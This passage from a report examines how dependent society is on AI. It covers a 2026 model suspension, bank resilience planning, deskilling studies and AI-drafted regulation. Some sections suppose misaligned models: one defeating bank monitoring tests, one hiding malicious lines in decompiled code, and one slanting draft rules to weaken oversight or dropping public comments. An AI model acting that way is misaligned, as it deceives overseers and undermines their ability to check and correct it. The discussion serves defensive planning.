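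According to an official cited by Defense One (2026), even the US National Security Agency's red teams, which attack systems to find their weaknesses, lost access to Mythos because their authority to use it came through Glasswing. On 26 June the government let some organisations use Mythos 5 again. *Policy Pulse* (2026) puts the number at about 100, all of them American operators or defenders of critical infrastructure. Everyone else waited longer, and on 30 June Anthropic was still negotiating access for Glasswing's foreign partners. The probability that AI is unusable when a problem arises therefore depends partly on where the defender is. That month it was higher for a power company in Seoul than for one in Texas, even if both had planned to use the same model.

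Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a stricter filter. Anthropic says the filter blocks more than 99% of attempts to use the technique Amazon found, but also more often blocks harmless coding requests, which then go to the older Claude Opus 4.8.

### What researchers measured in 2026

While Fable 5 was unavailable, developers went back to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 or Anthropic's earlier Opus models, The Next Web reports. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) uses the suspension to estimate what they lost by switching. It compares Fable 5 users with developers who never used the model, tracking the share of each group's proposed code changes that projects accepted (the merge rate) before the model's release, while it was available, during the suspension and after it returned. The best model that developers could still use in those weeks, Opus 4.8, trailed Fable 5 by 10.8 points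 on a coding benchmark called SWE-Bench Pro.

The paper's general conclusion, stated in its title, suggests that benchmark scores are a poor guide to how much people depend on a model. But the merge rate is a narrow measure. It would stay the same if developers proposed half as many changes and projects accepted the usual share, or if each change took twice as long to write. The method also assumes that both groups' merge rates would have changed in the same way without the suspension, but people who try a new model in its first three days may differ from those who don't.

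The evidence on security work consists of reports about who lost access. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) describes frustration in both industries, but that doesn't show how many flaws went unfound. In Anthropic's own tests, several weaker models, including Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5 had in the Amazon report. If those results are right, they suggest that defenders lost little on tasks of that difficulty. But Anthropic was arguing that the order was unnecessary, and the tests did not cover the harder work its partners wanted Mythos for.

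### Why a crisis would probably be worse

Neither order cut off access to all AI. In Italy, the coding assistant GitHub Copilot kept working. Kreitmeir and Raschky say that the chatbots Claude and Bard did too, although Bonabi and colleagues give later European launch dates for both. In 2026, most customers lost a model that had been available to them for only three days, and went back to whatever they had been using the week before. Because they still had older models, the 2026 cutoff tested how much people need the newest model rather than how much they need AI.

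Both interruptions were also short. For a few weeks, a team can postpone its hardest tasks or ask its most experienced members to work late. After six months, it would have to hire people, retrain its staff or give up part of the work. A long interruption would also give people time to relearn old methods, so the damage might not keep growing. How quickly they relearn depends on how much skill they have kept. Neither interruption tested this, because both were too short and came too early in the use of AI.

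The most important difference is that nobody had reason to distrust the models that remained. The Italian authority objected to how OpenAI handled personal data, and the US government feared what people might do with Fable 5. Neither suspected a model of having aims of its own. If Fable 5 had turned out to be misaligned, people would have suspected Opus 4.8 of the same problem, and customers might have had to rely on another company's model, such as GPT-5.5.

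The two cases may be harsher than some crises in one respect, because users got almost no warning. A developer with growing doubts about a model could announce its withdrawal weeks ahead. But organisations can't count on such notice. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the settlement between Anthropic and the government a "fragile truce", and Mayer Brown warns that the government could apply the same reasoning to any company that sells AI as a cloud service.

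### Measuring dependence before a cut-off

British financial regulators already require something close to a measure of dependence. Banks and other firms must identify their important services and set an impact tolerance for each, which is the most disruption the firm could tolerate. They must then show that they can stay within that limit under severe but plausible conditions.

Four weeks before the US order, the Bank of England, the Treasury and the Financial Conduct Authority issued a joint statement about frontier AI, the most advanced general-purpose models. They warned that these models can already hack better than a skilled practitioner, and do it faster and at lower cost. They said firms should fix vulnerabilities faster and in larger numbers, watch for weaknesses in their suppliers' software, be able to recover quickly from an attack, and make sure their boards understand the risk.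 The statement adds no new requirements (Baker McKenzie, 2026).

The statement is about attackers who use AI and does not discuss what happens if defenders lose theirs. It suggests that firms consider AI-enabled defences so they can respond about as fast as the attacks come. That is sensible advice on speed, but a bank that follows it also has to plan for losing those defences.

In *The AI Resilience Gap*, Shelby (2026) argues that existing rules already cover such losses, but that many firms probably aren't applying them to AI. Firms tend to check whether a model is accurate and fair without asking what happens to the service if the model becomes unavailable. The paper proposes a five-step method and sketches three examples, including a bank that has replaced its fixed rules for monitoring transactions with a machine-learning model. The figures below are invented to show how the steps would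 work for such a bank.

The bank first lists every AI component the service relies on, including those in software it has bought. It then rates how critical each component is and how easily the bank could do without it. Shelby calls a component substitutable if another model could take over in reasonable time, degradable if the service could revert to a simpler method, and irreducible if it has no workable fallback. If the bank has deleted its old rules, the monitoring model is both critical and irreducible, the most dangerous combination. If it has kept them, the model is degradable, at least on paper.

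The third step extends the impact tolerance to cover the quality of results as well as hours of downtime. A model can keep answering on time while its answers get worse, for example if criminals change their methods or a supplier changes the model without telling the bank. The bank could test the model every day on 200 past cases with known answers. If the model normally catches 180 and the bank treats anything under 160 as a failure, one day's test has about a 94% chance of revealing a fall in the true catch rate from 90% to 75%. To make the test cases harder for a misaligned model to recognise, the bank can use recent cases that its staff investigated without the model's help. These too leave out crimes that nobody noticed.

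The fourth step is to find out whether the fallback works. Say the model flags 1,000 payments a day, and a person needs six minutes to review each one. The bank's 20 reviewers, working seven hours a day, can handle 1,400. The fallback is the bank's old rules, which are cruder and flag 5,000 a day. Without the model, the queue therefore grows by 3,600 payments a day. If the impact tolerance is two days for each review, the queue gets too long before the first day is over. To keep up, the bank would need 72 reviewers. Shelby calls a fallback like this fictional, because it exists in the documents but the bank no longer has the people to run it. The bank could hire more reviewers, or narrow the old rules to the 1,400 riskiest payments and accept that it would miss more crime.

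Finally, the bank looks at everything it gets from the same provider. If the provider's models also run the bank's customer-service assistant, both services could fail at once. The backup plan for the assistant may move staff to the telephones, and some of them may also be the extra reviewers in the payments plan. Each plan could pass a test on its own, yet both could fail when they are needed together. The same problem can affect a whole industry if every bank plans to switch to the same second provider, and no bank can see this from its own records.

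The method has no trial results, and Shelby describes the three examples as stylised. Still, it requires firms to exercise their fallbacks, which would give a direct measure of dependence that the Italian and American cases could not. The bank could switch off the monitoring model for a day and count the payments left in the queue. If staff could use any other AI model during the exercise, the bank would be rehearsing for a repeat of June 2026. Barring all AI models would more closely simulate a crisis in which nobody knows which models to trust, and would show whether the reviewers can still judge a suspicious payment by themselves.

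## Whether people keep the skills to do without AI

A bank's reviewers can take over from a failed model only if they can still recognise a suspicious payment. Engineers faced this problem long before language models. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) discussed industrial plants where machines did the routine work and a human operator remained responsible for abnormal conditions. Bainbridge observes that designers who consider operators unreliable still leave them every task the designers can't work out how to automate (quoted in Inner Airmanship, *Isn't it ironic, don't you think*, 2018). Operators must therefore step in at the hardest moments, with little practice because the machine does the easy parts.

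Bainbridge warned that physical skills deteriorate when people don't use them. Human Factors 101's *The Ironies of Automation* (2020) adds that a person needs time to switch from watching a system to running it. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) explains that watching also takes skill, and that supervisors without it wouldn't know what they were looking for and would be useless if they had to take over.

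When people suspect the AI itself, they need their own skill to judge its output and then to do the work without it. Lost skill is therefore one reason T2, the adaptation time of a society that is used to AI and must do without it, could be so long. Bainbridge gave reasons to expect this loss, but how large it is and how quickly it happens have to be measured.

### Polish doctors before and after AI

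In a colonoscopy, doctors examine the large bowel with a camera to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of their performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system at the end of 2021 to mark suspected growths on the doctor's screen. The system switched on or off automatically depending on the date, so the same doctors still did some examinations without it. The study compared unassisted examinations from the three months before the AI arrived with unassisted ones from the three months after. It left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the AI's introduction, to give the doctors time to get used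 to it.

Before they began using AI, doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of unassisted colonoscopies (226 of 795). Afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without AI (145 of 648). Given the margin of error, the true fall could be from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged nearly 28 years of experience.

The study was observational, with no doctors randomly assigned to work without AI throughout, so something else that changed that winter could have caused the fall in detection. For example, the patients' median age dropped from 62 to 59, and more of them were men. Younger people have fewer adenomas and men have more, so these shifts partly cancel out, and detection was still lower after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. But they could adjust only for what the clinics had recorded, and the reason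 for the examination was unknown for more than a third of patients.

Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), suggested that the doctors' heavier workload might also explain the result, since colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. The real increase was probably larger, because the second figure leaves out those first 100 examinations at each centre. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, lists seasonal variation and longer-term trends as other possible causes. The review found no other study with direct evidence on whether doctors who have used AI get worse at working without it.

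The doctors in this study still did 47% of their examinations without AI in the second period, so the simplest account of deskilling, that people lose a skill because they stop practising it, doesn't fit well. If the AI did cause the fall, it more likely changed how carefully the doctors searched, perhaps because they had come to expect a marker on the screen. They might recover from a bad habit faster than from a lost skill. But in that case regular days without AI would not be enough to prevent the problem, which is discouraging for organisations that plan to keep staff in practice that way.

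A hospital would also struggle to notice the fall in detection. The average doctor in the study did about 42 unassisted examinations before the AI arrived and 34 after. With so few examinations, chance alone typically moves one doctor's detection rate by about ten percentage points in either direction, enough to hide a six-point fall. The researchers could see the change only when they pooled data from all four centres. The Hospitalist reports that detection fell at every centre, though by very different amounts.

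The AI may still be worth using. Budzyń and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised detection by 8.1 percentage points. That figure may overstate the benefit, however. If the doctors in those trials were already used to AI, they may have done worse in the examinations without it than they once would have.

### Programmers learning a new tool

Experienced people can lose a skill, and beginners who start with AI may never acquire it. The effect on beginners is easier to test, because researchers can assign people to learn something new with or without AI.

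Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, recruited 52 programmers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a library for running several tasks at once. Each had up to 35 minutes to write two small programs with Trio. Half, chosen at random, had an AI assistant that could produce the complete, correct code on request. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI.

The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on average, getting about half of the marks while the others got about two-thirds. The AI group finished only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be chance, but all of them completed both programs, while four of the 26 people without AI did not. The gap in scores was widest on debugging questions, which ask what is wrong with a piece of code. This is the skill people most need when they have to check an AI's code. Shen and Tamkin think the programmers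 without AI learned it by making more errors and having to fix them.

They also watched screen recordings of the AI group and sorted 24 of the people in it into six patterns of assistant use.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
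| Had it find and fix errors again and again | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked how the code worked | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |

The 12 people in the top three rows averaged 33%, and the 12 in the bottom three averaged 69%, about the same as the programmers who had no AI. The difference is suggestive, but the groups are small and the participants chose how they worked. People who ask how things work may learn better with or without an assistant.

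Another limit is that the trial measured what people knew just after a task of at most 35 minutes, so it can't show whether the gap would close after a month on the job. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, acknowledges this in its summary and suggests that AI could speed up work people already know how to do while hindering them from learning new skills. The trial also tested only a chat assistant, running GPT-4o, which people had to question step by step. Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be greater with agents that do the work without much prompting.

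The researchers had some trouble keeping participants from using AI. In an early pilot, 35% of those who were supposed to work without it used it anyway. In another, about 25% did so despite explicit warnings. The researchers switched to a different recruitment platform and checked the screen recordings. A bank that rehearses a day without its models would be wise to check whether staff are secretly using a chatbot, since that would make the fallback look better than it is.

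### Students with a chatbot and students with a tutor

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) compared two kinds of AI help among nearly 1,000 high-school mathematics students in Turkey, according to Knowledge at Wharton. Some students practised with a plain chatbot resembling ChatGPT. Others used a tutoring version, built with input from teachers, that gave hints instead of answers. The rest had only their usual materials. All the students later took a test without AI.

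KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that students who used the plain chatbot solved 48% more practice problems than those without AI, but scored 17% worse on the test. Students who used the tutor solved 127% more practice problems and did about as well on the test as those without AI. Neither tool improved test scores, so the gains in practice were a misleading sign of how much students had learned.

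Most students with the plain chatbot asked it for the answer, and PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* reports that the answer was right only 51% of the time. They may have done badly because they skipped the reasoning, or because they copied a lot of incorrect mathematics. A more accurate chatbot would reduce the errors they copied, but they would still skip the reasoning.

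*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with a total of 1,222 people in the United States. In the first, participants worked through 12 fraction problems. Some had GPT-5 in a sidebar, supplied with each solution, so they could get the answer just by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems to do alone. Those who had used the assistant solved 57% of them, while those who had never had it solved 74%.

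Part of that gap came from how the researchers selected their data. They dropped anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, which left more weak participants in the AI group because AI helped them pass. In the second experiment, they decided whom to drop using a short test that everyone took beforehand without AI. The gap shrank from 17 points to 6, with people who had lost the AI solving 71% of the problems and the others 77%. In the third, which tested reading comprehension, people who had lost the AI answered 76% of the questions correctly and the others 89%. So inaccurate answers can't fully explain the Turkish result, although the harm from accurate ones may be modest in arithmetic.

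People who had lost the AI also tended to give up more often. In the reading experiment, they skipped 8% of the questions, compared with 1% in the other group. Liu and colleagues suggest that once people have seen a machine finish a task in seconds, doing it unaided feels like more work than it used to. But participants received the same pay however they answered, so they lost no money by giving up. Operators in a real emergency would have strong reasons to try, and the experiments can't show whether the people who gave up were unwilling or unable to answer.

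Each session lasted about 15 minutes, and the test followed immediately. There is little evidence over longer periods. Liu and colleagues cite a 2025 trial by André Barcaui in which undergraduates showed lasting losses after AI-assisted coursework. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes work by Rani and colleagues that followed people over several weeks as they used AI to check claims. People did better with the AI's help, but their performance before receiving it did not improve, and their accuracy on new claims just after using it declined from week to week. The study had no comparison group without AI, so it is unclear whether AI caused the decline. The same paper mentions a 2024 study by Karny and colleagues, who found that AI helped people while they had it but detected neither learning nor loss afterwards.

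That neutral result matters because failing to learn from AI is different from getting worse. Shen and Tamkin mention research by Wiles and colleagues on consultants without technical training who did data science with AI. Wiles and colleagues compared the AI to an "exoskeleton", because the consultants lost their extra ability when they stopped using it. A firm staffed by such people has lost no skill, but it has taken on work that it could never do without AI.

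### Who does the reasoning

AI can also leave people more capable after they stop using it. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) tested this for the World Bank in Edo State, Nigeria. Secondary-school students were randomly assigned to an after-school English programme that used Microsoft's Copilot, a chatbot then based on GPT-4. The programme had 12 sessions over six weeks (Jaiyeola, *AI seen reducing students' two-year work to six weeks*).

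Students in the programme gained 0.31 standard deviations on the final assessment, which also covered digital skills and knowledge of AI that students would pick up by using a chatbot for six weeks. In English alone the gain was 0.23 standard deviations, enough to move an average student ahead of about 59% of the comparison group. Jaiyeola reports the researchers' estimate that this equals one and a half to two years of ordinary schooling, though the estimate is probably that high partly because students there usually learn little in a year. The programme also gave students extra hours of English after school, so some of the gain may be due to the lessons rather than the AI. Still, the students' English improved, and a student who has learned some grammar can use it without the chatbot.

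The most plausible difference between the good results and the bad ones is whether the person still does the reasoning. A student who gets a hint still has to work out the next step, which a finished answer makes unnecessary. Liu and colleagues found the same pattern within their AI group. Participants who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the later problems, while those who had asked for hints or clarifications solved 76%, almost the same as people who had never had the AI. The answer-seekers and hint-seekers had scored about the same on the test beforehand, which makes it less likely that the hint-seekers were just better at fractions.

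The evidence for this explanation is decent but incomplete. The Turkish trial is the strongest evidence because students were randomly assigned to the tutor, but the tutor differed from the chatbot in more than one way. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* notes that people in the other studies chose how to use the AI, and warns that none of these results establishes a lasting loss of skill. The colonoscopy study fits the explanation only loosely, because the doctors still did every examination themselves and at most left part of the visual search to the AI.

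When people can choose, most seem to ask AI for the answer rather than for help finding it. In Liu and colleagues' second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for solutions, and 27% for hints or clarifications. A tutoring program can withhold solutions from students. An employer could do the same with staff, but deadlines are a reason to let them get full answers.

Staying involved took Shen and Tamkin's programmers only slightly longer. Those who asked only about concepts took 22 minutes, and those who had the AI write everything took 19.5. But that job was small enough for a person to finish in half an hour. If an agent did two weeks of work in an hour and a person needed three days to follow its reasoning, requiring someone to follow it would give up most of the speed. This is a serious problem for advocates of AI-assisted adaptation, because the help that shortens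 adaptation time the most is also the help that teaches people the least. They could answer that a small group could keep in practice while the rest work at full speed. How small the group can be depends on the work, and especially on how well people can check results they can't produce themselves.

### Rebuilding the source code of old games

Video games are an unusually clear example of AI restoring something that people had lost. Companies sell games as compiled programs, which machines can run but people can barely read. The source code, which programmers can read and change, usually stays with the company and may disappear. Hobbyists recover it by decompilation, working backwards from the compiled program. Some want to run an old game on new machines or modify it, others look for glitches to use in speed runs, and archivists want to preserve the game.

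In matching decompilation, the strictest form of video game reverse engineering, volunteers write new source code that must compile, with the original compiler and settings, into a byte-for-byte copy of the published game. A programmer known as Encounter, who runs decomp.dev, a website that tracks these projects, wrote that even a moderately sized game used to take several active contributors years (quoted in Koebler, 2026, *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down*).

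AI agents suit this work well, according to TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids*, because an ordinary program can check each attempt by comparing the new bytes with the old ones. An agent can therefore keep trying for hours without a person grading its work. One developer used 17 agents to rebuild a playable version of a 2009 *Call of Duty* game. Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens* reports that 83% of the game's functions (the small units that make up a program) now match the original.

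AI has sped up this work, but not on its own. According to TechSpot, many of the games in the news already had five or six years of volunteer work behind them, and AI is largely finishing the last stretch, where such projects used to stall. The agents also rely on tools that people built for the purpose. If people had lost this expertise before AI arrived, the agents would have had less to start from.

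TechSpot notes that the same approach works beyond games, wherever someone can compare the output of an old program with that of a new one, including the overnight jobs that banks run on mainframes. AI may be able to turn a program that few people still understand into one that today's programmers can maintain. That would be a clear case of AI rebuilding a lost capacity, as advocates of defensive acceleration hope it will.

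The losses are harder to count. On 15 October 2026 Encounter announced that decomp.dev, a site that tracks the progress of volunteer projects, would close. *decomp.dev Disables Its Public Index as AI-Assisted Ports Strain the Community* (Kicevski, 2026) reports that the site instead turned off its public index and stopped accepting new projects, but still tracks existing ones. Encounter objected to people who copied unfinished projects, had AI complete them, and published the results without helping the original teams. The objection was not to AI itself, which Encounter thought could speed up the work considerably when people guide it and review the code. The site had displayed each project's progress because watching the figure rise kept volunteers motivated, but Encounter wrote that with AI this had become "a hollow numbers game".

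A skill can disappear this way even if no volunteer forgets anything, because experts leave when their work no longer earns them much satisfaction or credit, and newcomers then have fewer people to learn from. VGC's *One of the biggest game decompilation sites is closing* (2026) reports another of Encounter's objections, that decompilation was mainly research by volunteers who wanted to understand how the games worked. Many of the people now publishing quick PC conversions do not understand the code, and some of those conversions run but can't be extended with new features.

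The lost skill hardly matters for the narrow task of reproducing the old program, because a machine can check whether the new file is identical to the old one. Identical files behave the same way on the same machine, regardless of who wrote the source code or why. The check needs no AI or expert, and people still have the recovered code if the model that produced it is withdrawn.

A perfect match proves less about the source code itself. The compiler ignores comments and discards most names, so a model could label a function misleadingly and still match every byte. It could even add lines that take effect only when someone builds the game for a different kind of machine, as many hobbyists want to do. Somebody has to read the code to notice either trick. The 17% of *Call of Duty* functions that don't match haven't passed even this check, and the game being playable is little evidence of what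 they do in rare situations.

The larger difficulty comes when people alter the program, which is why they recover its source code. They can't check an altered game against the original, so they need someone who understands the code well enough to predict what a change will do and find the fault when it goes wrong. Shen and Tamkin's AI group fell furthest behind the programmers without AI on questions about finding faults. Such faults matter more in a bank's payment software, where a mistake might send money to the wrong place, than in a game, where it might make a character fall through the floor.

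Banks would also have a weaker check than the hobbyists. A program rewritten in a modern language can't match the old one byte for byte, so the bank has to feed both versions the same payments and compare the results. If it tests a million payments drawn at random from its records and finds no difference, it can be fairly confident that the new version mishandles fewer than about three in a million payments of the same kind. The test doesn't cover kinds of payment that are missing from the records.

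A few experts might still be enough for this sort of work, because a bank can keep running its old program until someone is free to review the new one, and one specialist can serve many banks in turn. Clinics can't share a few experts this way. If the AI failed in every clinic at once, each clinic would need its own doctors to find adenomas that day, and they would have no way to check during the examination which ones they had missed.

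## Drafting rules and policy with AI

People can test a rebuilt game or payment program against the original, but a new regulation has no original to test against. It can cite real statutes and get every fact right but still be a bad rule, and people may disagree about whether it is. Rules are also one of the main ways a society adapts to AI, and someone has to write each new reporting duty, safety standard or limit on automation. If AI could draft them in minutes, governments might respond to new problems much sooner.

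### The Department of Transportation's plan

In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation (DOT) planned to write regulations with its own version of Google's Gemini model. DOT's rules cover aircraft, gas pipelines and freight trains carrying toxic chemicals, among other things. More than 100 employees had attended a demonstration in December.

Under the plan, an employee gives Gemini a topic and the model drafts a notice of proposed rulemaking, the document in which an agency explains a planned rule and invites comments. One attendee at a demonstration recalled the presenter saying that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work and staff could do the rest. The presenter typed in keywords for a topic the audience had suggested, and Gemini produced something that looked like a notice. One employee noticed that it seemed to lack the regulatory text, the part that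 becomes law. Most of a notice is preamble, which explains the rule, and another employee recalled the presenter dismissing most of the preamble as "word salad".

Complex rules can take months or years to write. Gregory Zerzan, DOT's general counsel, told a meeting in January that getting a draft from Gemini should take no more than 20 minutes and that a rule should go from idea to White House review in 30 days. According to notes of the meeting, he wanted a lot of rules that were "good enough", not perfect or even very good.

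That standard can be defended in an emergency, when an adequate rule this month may prevent more harm than an excellent one in two years, and the agency can amend it later. But Zerzan was describing routine practice at a department whose mistakes can kill people, which worried the staff. They said that writing rules requires knowledge of the subject and of existing statutes, regulations and court decisions. One expected the job to shrink to proofreading. Mike Horton, DOT's acting chief AI officer until August 2025, compared the plan to having a high-school intern write the rules.

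Outside experts were more divided. Some thought Gemini could save time as a closely supervised research assistant. Ben Winters of the Consumer Federation of America pointed out that the government had just lost many of its specialists. DOT had nearly 4,000 fewer employees than at the start of the administration, out of 57,000, and had lost more than 100 attorneys. In *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans* (2026), Jordan Ascher, a lawyer at the policy group Governing for Impact, objected to outsourcing so much of a job that legal and policy experts normally do.

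The plan may have been partly publicity. Zerzan called the U.S. Department of Transportation (DOT) the first agency fully equipped to draft rules with AI, but two senior technology officials in the administration told ProPublica they doubted it. Still, the aim was already official, as *Part I-AI Use Case Strategic Alignment*, part of DOT's strategy for 2026 and 2027, lists "AI-assisted rulemaking" as a way to give innovators a faster path to market. By January, according to an employee, DOT had also used AI to draft a still-unpublished rule for the Federal Aviation Administration.

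A department-wide AI policy (U.S. Department of Transportation, 2026) followed, dated 26 August but with its effective date still given as "JULY XX". It requires a qualified employee to review and validate AI results that go into a final action document. This is stricter than the December presentation, but the policy doesn't specify how much time the employee should have or what validation involves.

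Other agencies have moved more cautiously. The Society of Environmental Journalists' *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* summarizes a report that several are using or testing AI, mainly to manage public comments. According to the report, former officials warn that courts could overturn actions involving AI. Newhouse (2026), in *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*, describes a related worry that agencies will find it harder to explain and defend decisions made with AI.

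### Which stages get faster

A US agency usually has to publish a proposed rule, let the public comment, respond to the significant comments and publish a final version with its reasons. These requirements come mainly from the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. A White House office also reviews important rules before the agency proposes them and again before it publishes the final version. The table shows an invented timetable for one rule, with AI speeding up the two stages that consist mostly of reading and writing.

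| Stage | Days without AI | Days with AI | What limits the speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| From idea to complete draft | 180 | 30 | Research, writing and checking |
| First White House review | 60 | 60 | Reviewers and negotiation between agencies |
| Public comment | 60 | 60 | Time the public needs to respond |
| Answering comments and revising | 120 | 60 | Reading, judgement and writing |
| Second White House review | 60 | 60 | Reviewers and negotiation between agencies |
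| Wait before the rule takes effect | 30 | 30 | Usually a legal minimum |
| Total | 510 | 300 | |

The 30-day target shortens the first stage by 83%, but that alone would cut the total time by only 29%. Combined with the faster response to comments, it would cut the total by 41%. Even if both writing stages took no time, the rule would still take 210 days.

A court challenge may come next. Suppose that courts overturn 10% of carefully written rules, and that each defeat adds a year of litigation and a complete second attempt, which then survives. The careful rule then takes about 598 days on average. The quick rule takes 300 days, plus another 665 if courts overturn it, so Zerzan's standard still saves time on average until courts overturn about 45% of quick rules. This calculation leaves out the harm a bad rule does while it is in force, which for a pipeline standard could easily matter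 more than the delay.

In an emergency, an agency with good cause can skip the proposal and comment period and issue a binding rule at once. Writing then takes up most of the remaining time, so AI saves a larger share of it. But outsiders don't get to read the draft before it becomes law. An AI crisis is a likely occasion for such a rule, and officials would then have the most reason to distrust an AI drafter.

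Ascher's *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026) proposes that agencies produce no more AI text than their staff can properly review. If a preamble contains 400 claims about facts, costs and law, and each takes 15 minutes to verify, checking one draft would take 100 hours, which fits into Zerzan's 30 days. Checking ten drafts a month would take 1,000 hours, or about six people working on nothing else.

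Ascher also argues that agencies should not use AI for a task if checking the answer takes about as much effort as doing the work. A lawyer can read one court decision and see whether a model has applied it correctly. But to confirm that a rule is consistent with every relevant decision, the lawyer would have to search for any the model left out. In *Don't Believe the Hype*, a memo for the advocacy group Public Citizen, Skerry goes further, arguing that verifying an AI-written rule, including what is missing from it, would probably take longer than having experts develop it. Public Citizen opposes AI at every stage of rulemaking, and Skerry gives no timings. But the claim is plausible for the search for omissions, which is much the same problem as withholding.

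Some jobs pass Ascher's test easily. The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal agency that advises the others on procedure, has recommended using AI to find typing errors, wrong cross-references and redundant rules in existing regulations. An official can look up a cross-reference in a minute. These uses save much less time than drafting with AI would, though they could help an agency with thousands of pages to keep up to date.

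### Sorting comments from the public

A proposed rule can attract thousands of public comments, which are slow to read. The Department of Transportation's AI strategy includes a tool that would categorize and summarize them. The Society of Environmental Journalists notes that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention already uses generative AI to analyze comments.

The UK government has tested a similar tool, Consult, against human readers. In 2025 it used Consult on more than 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation about regulating non-surgical cosmetic procedures, such as lip fillers. The model generated a list of themes for each question, officials corrected the list, and the model then assigned the responses to themes. Because this was the tool's first live use, officials also reviewed every response. The government reported that the model's results were nearly identical to the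 officials' results.

High overall agreement is reassuring about the general picture but is weaker evidence about rare responses. Suppose the model and the officials agree on 95% of 2,000 responses and differ on the other 100. If those 100 are a random mixture, the minister gets almost the same summary either way. If they are the 100 responses in which doctors describe the same dangerous loophole, the summary loses its most useful item, even though the agreement rate is still 95%. The test also required officials to read every response, and doing that every time would remove most of the saving.

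Ascher suggests two tests that take less work. An agency could run the tool on an old rule and compare the summary with the analysis its staff wrote at the time, or it could check whether the tool identifies a sample of new comments that staff consider significant. Both tests would catch an error-prone model, but a misaligned one might do well on them and still leave out a comment that staff had not read.

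Public comment has a further safeguard that drafting lacks, because whoever wrote an omitted comment can notice that it is missing. A trade association or a safety group can read the final rule's preamble to see whether the agency answered its comment, and can sue if it didn't. Withholding material is therefore riskier for a model that sorts comments than for one that drafts. The protection is uneven, since a retired engineer with a decisive objection probably has no lawyer. It also works only after the agency has decided.

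AI also increases the number of comments. Skerry describes how Southern California's air pollution authority rejected a plan to phase out gas appliances after receiving more than 20,000 AI-generated comments against it. An agency that receives that many comments almost needs AI to sort them. If it then uses AI to draft the replies, few people take part in any of the exchange. At a conference in January, Justin Ubert of DOT's transit administration predicted that people would eventually just monitor interactions between AI systems.

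### How an accurate draft can still be slanted

False statements are the easiest errors to catch. In September 2026, Techdirt's *Court Tells HHS To Stop Using AI To Cite Fake Studies* described a ruling on the US health department's grant solicitations, which had cited studies that did not exist. Techdirt blames AI for the citations. The same mistake could occur in the preamble to a regulation, and anyone who looked for the study would find that it did not exist.

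A draft can be slanted without containing a false statement. Suppose an agency wants AI companies to report dangerous behaviour by their models. One draft requires a report within 72 hours of the company first suspecting an incident, and another within 72 hours of the company confirming one. Both are lawful and clear, and a proofreader could approve either. Under the second, a company still investigating after six months would not yet have to report anything. The preamble might justify this choice with a true and sensible-sounding point about avoiding false alarms.

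A misaligned model could write the second draft to weaken oversight, or leave out a power to order a shutdown until someone asked for it. An honest model trained on a lot of industry writing could produce the same text. A reviewer can't tell from the text which model wrote it, because the right wording depends on what the rule is for and how much delay the public will accept. Machine checks work for proofs and code, but there is no equivalent for judging a rule's wording.

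Ascher recommends instructing the model to present counterarguments and asking it the same question several times, since varying answers reveal uncertainty. These steps help with random errors and with a model's tendency to agree with its user. But a consistent slant would appear in every answer, and that agreement would make the slanted answers look more reliable.

### Experiments with biased writing assistants

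Reviewers are supposed to notice and correct a slant. Researchers have tested how well ordinary people do this by giving them deliberately biased AI assistants.

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) reports an early experiment in which 1,506 people were asked to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant configured to argue for one side. Everyone then took a survey about social media, and 500 independent judges assessed the opinions in the posts. The assistant influenced both the posts and the survey answers. The effect on the survey answers matters more, because people gave them without the assistant, whereas the posts could contain its phrases.

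A larger study from Cornell University, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, appeared in *Science Advances* in March 2026. In PsyPost's article *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, lead author Sterling Williams-Ceci said one motive was how common AI writing assistants have become, for example in email and document editors. The study included two experiments with 2,582 people in total. The researchers registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results later. Participants wrote about public issues, including the death penalty, while an assistant suggested biased ways to complete their sentences.

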